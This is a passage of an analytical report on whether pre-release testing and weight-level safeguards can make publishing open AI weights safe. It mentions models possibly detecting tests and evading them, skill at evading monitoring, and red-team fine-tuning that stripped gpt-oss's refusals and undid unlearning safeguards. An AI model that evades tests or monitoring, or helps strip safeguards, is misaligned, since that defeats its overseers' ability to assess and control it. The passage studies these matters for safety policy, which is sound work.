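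Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attempt to have the AI model Mythos Preview improve on known attacks against the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), one of the most closely studied methods of encrypting data. The first runs ended with the model reporting that AES was too hard. A researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" and need a good deal of prompting. The model then rewrote its own working instructions to aim for new ideas, and soon found some. The researcher next gave it a harder version of the problem and sent three more messages, in effect telling it not to change the target or settle for easy results. Within days it had found a way to make the best known attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster.

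A tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded that Mythos Preview could not improve on existing attacks against AES. The model later succeeded because of persistence, a better scaffold and about $100,000 of computing. None of the researcher's messages suggested how to do it. The same model also found a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, in about 60 hours and for a similar sum.

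Neither result endangers anyone. HAWK is not in use, and the AES attack works only against a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and even then needs an impossibly large amount of data. It is unclear whether Anthropic had looked for such attacks before it announced the model in April 2026. By then it had reported flaws in how programmers had implemented cryptography, but not in the algorithms themselves. The AES work is therefore good evidence that a competent team can give up too early, but it does not show that the tests before the April launch missed anything.

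It also suggests that testers may have trouble recognising a success. The researchers were not specialists in cryptography, and two of them needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the new AES attack was correct. A team with a release date to meet may not have that long.

A failure to find a dangerous ability therefore means little unless we know how hard the testers tried and whom they were imitating. Zhang proposes that, before testing begins, developers specify the imagined attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and available time. If testers imitate a novice with a free weekend, their results are a poor guide to what a criminal group could do with $100,000 and six months.

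Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing can rule out misuse only if the testers are better than any likely attacker at finding and using dangerous abilities. With a closed model, testers have a good chance of outdoing most attackers because they can work with a version that does not refuse, train it further for dangerous tasks and use tools that outsiders lack. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can do much the same, and Barnett and Thiergart describe the two sides as "on essentially the same footing". Testers would probably still outdo amateurs, but they might not outdo a state's intelligence service. Barnett and Thiergart add that such a service has little reason to use a model no better than its own staff, so the problem is more serious for models that exceed human ability or can automate attacks on a large scale.

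Failing to bring out a model's abilities during testing can matter more than leaving some targets untested. The next table uses the earlier example of 200 independent routes to compare perfect tests with tests that detect a danger only 80% of the time. The percentages are the chance that testing leaves at least one danger undetected.

| Share of routes tested | Perfect tests | Tests that detect 80% of dangers |
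|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 70% |
| 90% | 18% | 43% |
| 100% | 0% | 33% |

With these invented figures, testing every route with 80% reliability leaves more risk than testing 90% of them perfectly. A developer with a limited budget might therefore reduce risk more by testing fewer routes more thoroughly.

### Abilities added after release

People may find ways to do more with a model after its weights are published, with or without changing the weights. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues used eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or the equivalent, to improve an agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises called InterCode CTF. Its performance rose by more than 40% relative to its starting point, without outside help. Renting this much computing power probably costs well under $100. Hacking suits this kind of improvement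 because an attempt either works or does not, so an attacker can try many variations and keep the successful ones. A 40% gain on exercises does not by itself make an agent dangerous, but it could push a model over a threshold that it had narrowly stayed below.

Besides training a downloaded model further, users can combine it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper machines or build it into an agent with access to tools, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says testers should try a reasonable range of such changes, but they can try only the methods that exist at the time, as the case of Llama 3 405B shows.

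All three gaps affect closed models too, but a developer that still controls its model can test it again when a new technique appears and act on the result, so the original test only has to be right until the next one. For an open-weight model, the test before release has to be right for as long as anyone keeps a copy, including against methods that do not exist yet. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after its release, when others have already misused it.

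This worry has limits. By the time someone finds a way to make an old model dangerous, newer open-weight models may well be more capable, in which case the old one would add little risk. Defenders can also use the new technique. Developers can leave a safety margin by publishing only models that fall well short of dangerous ability even after the best available training. But no one knows how large the margin should be, and allowing for the jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows would have required quite a wide one.

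### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers sometimes hope that "precursor" abilities, milder skills that should appear before the dangerous ones, will warn them in time. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that they always would, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives their doubt some support. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox web browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced a month later, produced 181 working exploits.

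Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and attribute them to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. But Anthropic certainly meant to build a better programmer, and someone who understands code well enough to repair a flaw is part of the way to exploiting it. Some improvement in these abilities was therefore predictable, though its size seems to have been much harder to foresee.

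Outside testers agree that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance. The UK's AI Security Institute called it "a step up over previous frontier models". The institute tracks the length of hacking task that the best models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, although it is unclear whether they started a new trend or were a one-off jump. The institute also found that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks by itself, as Help Net Security reported in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

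This is better evidence that forecasts miss dangerous abilities than that tests do. Anthropic found the hacking ability before any general release, partly through the kind of trials it already ran regularly, and at first gave the model only to selected partners so that they could repair their software. One short instruction to look for a flaw worked on many programs, so the testers did not need a separate test for each. An open-weight developer who ran the same trials before publication would have had the same warning.

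That developer would also have needed to look beyond the standard benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's, so the team turned to searching real software for unknown flaws, which takes more time and skill. Anthropic acknowledges in the *System Card* that it found oversights late in the process that might have led it to underestimate the model, and that it increasingly relies on subjective judgement. The tests produced the right warning, but Anthropic withheld the model from general release on its own judgement, not because of a threshold fixed in advance. It says the decision did not stem from the requirements of its written safety policy.

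### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries in the preceding months, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, unlike the programming errors that Mythos Preview had found in cryptographic software. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newest US standards, which rely on different mathematics.

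Replacing cryptography takes a long time. ABC News (2026) reports in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* that American and British authorities had aimed to finish switching to newer methods by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI have now moved up the switch in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. If a developer had published a model's weights before anyone noticed that it could find weaknesses in cryptography, attackers could have searched for them while defenders were still making the switch.

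But the case offers only limited support for the coverage premise, because both companies found the weaknesses by deliberately testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, as they usually do. They have not named the algorithms, explained their methods or given exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how much effort the discoveries took, whether the researchers expected them, or whether a model already in public use could have made them with enough prompting.

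Anthropic and OpenAI could respond as they did because they had kept control of their models. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks. Since the two companies found weaknesses independently, the ability to find them probably comes from general progress in AI rather than from something unusual about one model. Developers of open-weight models may therefore reach it too, and they will learn of it before release only if they think to test for skill in cryptography and search as hard as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

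## Whether tests need to cover every target

No developer could test a model against every program, bank and laboratory technique that someone might want to attack or abuse. Defenders of the test-first approach can accept this and still deny that tests must cover every target, because a test on one target may also show how the model would perform on many others. How much it shows depends on what the targets have in common.

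### Many targets, few routes to harm

A criminal would probably break into a hospital, a water company and a law firm in much the same way: by finding a flaw in software they run, writing a program that exploits it, and working through the network from there. Testers who measure how well a model does these things learn something about the risk to all three, and to thousands of other organisations they have never heard of.

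The same procedure can also work on several targets. Software makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, summarises an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. A tester who saw the first attack succeed would have had good reason to expect the others. But all six were releases of one browser, so they are weaker evidence that the skill carries over to different software.

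There are also fewer routes to severe harm than kinds of misuse. Zhang notes that MIT's AI Risk Repository lists more than 1,700 risks. AI companies' published safety frameworks concentrate on far fewer, and nearly all of them set thresholds for offensive hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of this narrowing is reasonable, because the claim that restriction is necessary concerns severe harm, and many of the catalogued risks are not ways for a criminal to do severe harm with a downloaded model. Still, the companies used their judgement to choose which dangers to include, and they could have left something out.

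The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 only partly fit this reply. A weakness in a widely used algorithm affects every system that relies on it, so nobody had to examine those systems one by one. But breaking an algorithm is mathematical work, and ordinary hacking tests measure whether a model can find and exploit programming mistakes, so a developer that ran only those tests could have missed the weaknesses.

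Grouping targets by route therefore makes testing far more manageable, because testers no longer need to think of every target. A smaller coverage problem remains, since they still need to notice when a model makes a route possible that was not on their list.

### Testing by type of attacker

Testers can also organise their work around the people who might misuse a model, as Zhang proposes. Zhang's profile of an attacker has six attributes, including technical skill and available time, each with several levels based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. A developer would choose the levels before testing, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial so that they cannot adjust it to suit the results.

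Security specialists already have catalogues of how attackers behave, such as MITRE ATT&CK, but they compile these from past attacks. Zhang wants profiles that testers can write before anyone has misused the new model. The profiles would also make clear which kind of attacker each test assumes. Developers mainly use automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and trials that compare what people achieve with and without the model. Each method represents a different kind of attacker, but developers often don't say which.

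One demanding test can cover many weaker attackers. If a skilled, well-funded group cannot carry out an attack with the model's help, an amateur with less skill and money almost certainly cannot either. But if the group succeeds, the result does not show whether an amateur would, or whether the group needed the model. Testers would have to run further trials with weaker attackers and with groups that do not have the model.

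Developers would also have to be selective about which attacker profiles they test. With six attributes and only three levels for each, there are 3⁶, or 729, possible profiles, of which a developer could test perhaps a handful. For an open-weight model, these should include attackers who will have better tools a few years from now. Zhang's taxonomy covers only the two groups of dangers that most companies already test for. It should make those tests more realistic, but it is unlikely to reveal a route that nobody has considered.

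### Abilities that rise together

A stronger reply to the problem of unlisted routes to harm is that models with one dangerous ability tend to have others. A model that reasons well, writes good code and works persistently will probably be better than its predecessor at many harmful tasks, including some that nobody has tested. If so, a model's poor performance on several dangerous tasks is evidence that it would also do poorly on the others.

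An invented example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a general dangerous ability. If it does, the ability shows up in each domain half the time, and if it does not, the model is harmless everywhere. Testers examine three domains and find nothing. A model with the general ability would pass all three tests with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, and a model without it would always pass. The chance that this model has the ability is now

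(0.2 × 0.125) / (0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8) ≈ 3%

The three tests have therefore also lowered the risk in domains the testers never examined. The next table compares this with a case where each domain starts with the same 10% risk, but the risks are independent.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Abilities rise together | Domains are independent |
|---|---|---|
| In one particular untested domain, before any tests | 10% | 10% |
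| In the same domain, after three clean tests elsewhere | 1.5% | 10% |
| In at least one of 20 untested domains, after three clean tests elsewhere | 3% | 88% |

If dangerous abilities are independent, clean tests in some domains provide no information about the rest, which is why untested routes added up so quickly in the earlier calculation with 200 routes. The coverage premise is persuasive if these abilities are mostly independent, but much less so if they mostly rise together.

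The available evidence suggests that abilities are related, though not perfectly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. As the explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a common version of the method, a model with ability θ has an expected score of

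1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

on a benchmark of difficulty b, where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Since the formula contains only one number for the model, analysts can estimate that number from some benchmarks and use it to predict the results of others. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a similar two-step method, first predicting a general measure of ability and then using it to forecast scores on particular tests. Neither method would be much use if abilities were unrelated.

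But a single number can hide large differences between a model's abilities. Zhang points out that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, led all models in searching and browsing the web at its release, although open-weight models generally trailed closed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them, even though the two skills are closely related. Developers can also create such differences on purpose by removing dangerous material from the training data.

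The 3% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If the general ability showed up in only one domain in ten, three clean tests would lower the chance that the model has it from 20% to only 15%. All the tests might also miss the ability for the same reason, perhaps because the model detects that it is being tested. If a model with the ability had a 30% chance of escaping every test this way, three clean tests would leave a 9% chance that the model has it, and further tests could not lower that below 7%.

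Because abilities are related, a bad result is also more worrying. In the example, one failed test would prove that the model has the general ability and raise the risk in each untested domain from 10% to 50%. Zhang observes that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make leading models valuable seem to be the same ones that make them dangerous. This reply therefore most helps developers of less capable models, which may pass every test. Developers of the most capable models should probably expect to fail some tests, and the relation between abilities would then be a reason for caution about publishing the model at all.

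### Perplexity as a general yardstick

If a model's abilities rise together, regulators might replace lists of targets with a limit on general ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually followed the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

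log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of e^0.69, or about 2, which is the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss, and they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. The second stage is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

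OpenAI released measurements for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. This means the typical probability a new model gives to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. The sample is small. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

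Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki admits to not knowing what these abilities will be and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". This is very close to the coverage premise. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they are much better at understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with a call for agreed limits and for safeguards before each step up.

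These proposals concern the development of models, whether or not anyone publishes them. A regulator could adapt them to open-weight release by forbidding developers to publish the weights of models whose log-perplexity is below a certain threshold. This would avoid the need to list every possible misuse, but it would require choosing the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity values.

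Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with scores from Anthropic's composite measure of ability, shown in the table. The scores appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, and in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

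| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also objects that developers could evade a limit with almost no downside, because some changes to training raise the measured loss without making the model weaker. Kaplan's third objection is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

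Davidmanheim adds that figures from different companies are not comparable. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a word equally well, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into three, the first model's loss per token will be 50% higher. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character. They would still need a shared sample of text that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret.

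The first objection is weaker than it may appear for open-weight models. Anyone with enough money and skill can download a model and add reinforcement learning, so its ability score at release may understate what it could become. Loss gives some indication of this potential. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, for example, its score of 127 would have been a poor guide to what others might have built on them, because o1 and o3 were much more capable at roughly the same loss. But a low loss doesn't show whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge, and loss measured on a company's own code probably predicts ability in programming better than ability in biology.

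Kaplan would track loss together with the ability of finished models, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. This combination might work reasonably well as an early warning, but it would not show that testing makes restriction unnecessary. A general limit makes up for incomplete tests by banning the release of every model above a certain capability level, including some that may be harmless.

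### Closed models as a trial run

The last reply relies on experience with earlier models instead of tests. The best closed models usually reach the public before open-weight models of similar ability, so people have some time to discover what such models can do. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, considers open-weight models the mildest of the major AI risks partly for this reason. He writes that developers publish them after testing, and after similarly capable models have been available through an API for some time.

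How long open-weight models take to match closed ones depends on what one measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day each model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Other estimates compare averages or particular groups of tests.

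| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, on average, on its Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete, using METR's data | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index, when the weights came out on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | Progress Index, when the weights came out on 1 December 2026 | 175 days |
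| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI puts the average difference in 2026 at 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the gap resets with every round of releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind when its weights came out but 93 days behind by 3 December, because no stronger open-weight model had replaced it. *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on private questions, which may mean that some open-weight developers tune their models to the public questions.

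The lag has also shrunk. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag on another Artificial Analysis index peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and later fell to 2 to 3.5 months. An average can mislead because an open-weight model may catch up sooner in a dangerous field than it does overall. Zhang cites OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. When an open-weight model leads in some skill, as Kimi K2.5 did in web search, nobody has been able to test that level of skill in a closed model first.

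A few months without known misuse of a closed model are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the model was running with filters, refusals and account checks. The model may be harmless, or those safeguards may have stopped people who would otherwise have misused it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the chance of a visible incident within four months is 60% if it is freely available without safeguards, but only 10% with them. Four months without an incident would then lower the probability that the model is dangerous to 9% if it had no safeguards, but only to 18% if it had them.

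The trial provides the least evidence about misuse when safeguards are strictest. *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable refuses biology questions, so ordinary use of it reveals little about how much an unguarded model would help someone make a pathogen. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, so most people who might have abused its hacking ability had no access to it.

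In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander expects misuse to give warning, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and governments will react to the first deaths. Alexander acknowledges the main difficulty: bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in between. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would take more than three years, probably long enough for some warning. But progress can come in jumps, as it did with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview.

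The lag is more useful for finding dangers than for proving that there are none. When a closed model is found to have a dangerous ability, every open-weight developer learns of a new test to run. Since December 2026, for instance, they have all had reason to test for skill in cryptography, even though Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their methods secret. Developers of closed models can also see what people try to do with them, including attempts that their safeguards stop. They could make the lag far more informative by sharing records of these attempts with other developers and governments, along with the results of tests on versions of their models that do not refuse requests.

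## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

The fourth premise of the argument for restriction is that no other safeguard is robust. Developers could refute it by building robust safeguards into the weights, since every copy would include them. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training on enough data can undo any such safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal too burdensome. How burdensome it must be depends on the attacker. A safeguard that costs $100 to remove will stop only casual misusers. If removal cost as much as training a comparable model from scratch, the safeguard would be effectively permanent, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from the published weights.

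### Suppressing an ability after training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely intact. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the AI developer Thinking Machines explains how it decides what to publish, does not count refusal training as a durable safeguard.

Unlearning is more ambitious because it aims to destroy the dangerous knowledge. The developer trains a finished model to get worse at a collection of dangerous text while staying good at a collection of harmless text. One method, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal response to dangerous text so that it no longer resembles the original. Another method, MaxEnt, makes the model as uncertain as possible about the next word in a dangerous passage.

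Models treated in these ways can do well on ordinary safety tests, but much of the knowledge seems to remain in the weights, and a little further training makes it usable again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers trained their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A company could therefore disable the safeguard by accident when it trains a model on its own documents.

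Tamper-resistant training is meant to stop people from undoing a model's safeguards. The developer simulates an attempt to undo the safeguard, adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails, and repeats this many times. Each method trains against only a narrow class of attacks, so a model that withstands one kind may fail against another. Casper and colleagues add that models that resist tampering for longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. They suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, but think some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply enough from a finished model.

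### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous knowledge, so the knowledge doesn't have to be removed later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. The models differed mainly in how much biology the researchers had removed from that text. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about techniques that are relevant to biological weapons but harmless to discuss.

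Their filter had two stages. The first kept any training document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of key terms, which was about 92% of documents. Another language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. In the second stage, the researchers used a small classifier to separate the remaining documents that dealt with dangerous biology from those that only shared some of its vocabulary. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything flagged by the word list, which was 8.4% of the main training text and a slightly larger share of the text in the final phase.

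The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, in which a model cannot compare the possible answers side by side. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology by training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once). The filtered models resisted this better than models with any of the safeguards developers add after training. Further training on encyclopedia articles did not weaken the protection from filtering at all.

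Filtering does much less to stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood attacks that used both further training and supplied documents.

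It is unclear how much this matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model. But a model might still explain the paper or connect it with others. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the literature better than novices do, and suspect the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with internet access, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

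The models in the experiment were also small by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights. The models could answer questions but were not trained as chatbots or agents. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, so a low score does not directly show that a model would be useless to someone planning an attack.

### Reconciling a few dozen steps with ten thousand

In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) estimated that the best techniques usually resist "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of hostile training. The estimate covers only safeguards that developers add after training, so it does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose tampering experiments Casper had led months earlier. In the same talk, Casper said that curating the training data improves resistance about tenfold.

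| Source | Safeguard | Who tested it | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper, talk | Added after training | Not specified | A few dozen to 200 steps |
| Casper and colleagues | Added after training | Researchers other than its inventors | Several hundred steps |
| Casper and colleagues, on papers that propose defences | Added after training | Often its inventors | Thousands or tens of thousands of examples |
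| O'Brien and colleagues | Data filtering | Its inventors | Up to 10,000 steps, the most they tried |

The third row looks larger partly because it counts examples rather than steps. A model usually learns from several examples in each step. O'Brien and colleagues used 16, and at that rate 10,000 examples would take only 625 steps. The rest of the difference probably reflects who did the testing, since safeguards have tended to do worse when outsiders attack them. That is also a reason for some caution about the 10,000 steps, because the people who built the filter chose the attacks.

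Even if the figure is right, it represents little computing. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would probably cost around $100 to rent for that long. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage several thousand.

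O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge. The WMDP question sets and accompanying documents reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create, and that material is fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous documents would take more expertise and be harder to do unnoticed, but nobody knows how large or how good such a collection has to be. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering still makes a model considerably less useful to a novice, who lacks the expertise to replace what is missing. It would do less against a state weapons programme, which has its own experts.

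### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues ran OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker's part, using OpenAI's own training methods.

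The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of ability on general benchmarks. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in hacking, using practice exercises from security competitions.

The biology version improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill. In outside tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with a browser. The hacking version also scored below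 o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. These comparisons support OpenAI's conclusion that the altered gpt-oss-120b was also below that level.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look slightly more dangerous than it was, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the others the same hostile training. But attackers have since had more than a year to develop better methods.

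The refusals did not survive, and OpenAI published the model because it was not capable enough to be very dangerous without them. Thinking Machines released the weights of its Inkling models for the same reason. It had trained versions that comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. A developer whose model is highly capable in these fields could run the same test, but would probably get a worrying result. Thinking Machines says it expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

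OpenAI had also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, with discouraging results. It applied the filters for dangerous material it had developed for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. After both were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well in biology.

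This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to discard every relevant document, while OpenAI kept about half of the datasets in question. Scientific facts tend to appear in many papers, so a model trained on half of them may still learn most of the facts. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but seems sensitive to how developers do it. They also complain that companies rarely disclose how much data they removed, so a company's statement that it filtered its training data is weak evidence of safety unless tests show that the model lacks the knowledge.

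### Keeping a dangerous skill in a separable part

Filtering makes a model less useful to honest users, since a model that knows no virology can't help develop a vaccine. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. The work on removable compartments that Amodei mentioned is an attempt to get both models from a single training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes the method, which researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic call GRAM.

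Each layer of the model gets a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The layer adds their outputs together:

output = m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

Here x is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is on and always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in the virology module, which the developer can delete to produce a version without virology. With four modules, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions. A developer could publish the weights of the core alone and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted laboratories.

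Roland and colleagues measured success by what they call the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology, for example, means the model predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer keeps and as low as possible for those it removes.

| Experiment | What the ratio measures | Data filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
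| Children's stories, 26 million weights | Topics kept | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Children's stories, 26 million weights | One removed topic | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Scientific text and code, 800 million weights, half the data labelled | Removed subjects | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The ratios for removed subjects look high because much of predicting a scientific paper is predicting ordinary English, which a model learns from the rest of its training data. These ratios fell as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size. This suggests that removal works better in larger models, although the largest model tested had less than 1/500 as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

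The last row matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. When the researchers left half the training data unlabelled, the filtered model learned a good deal about the forbidden subjects from documents the filter had missed. In GRAM, the relevant module seems to have absorbed much of that material, so the developer could still delete it.

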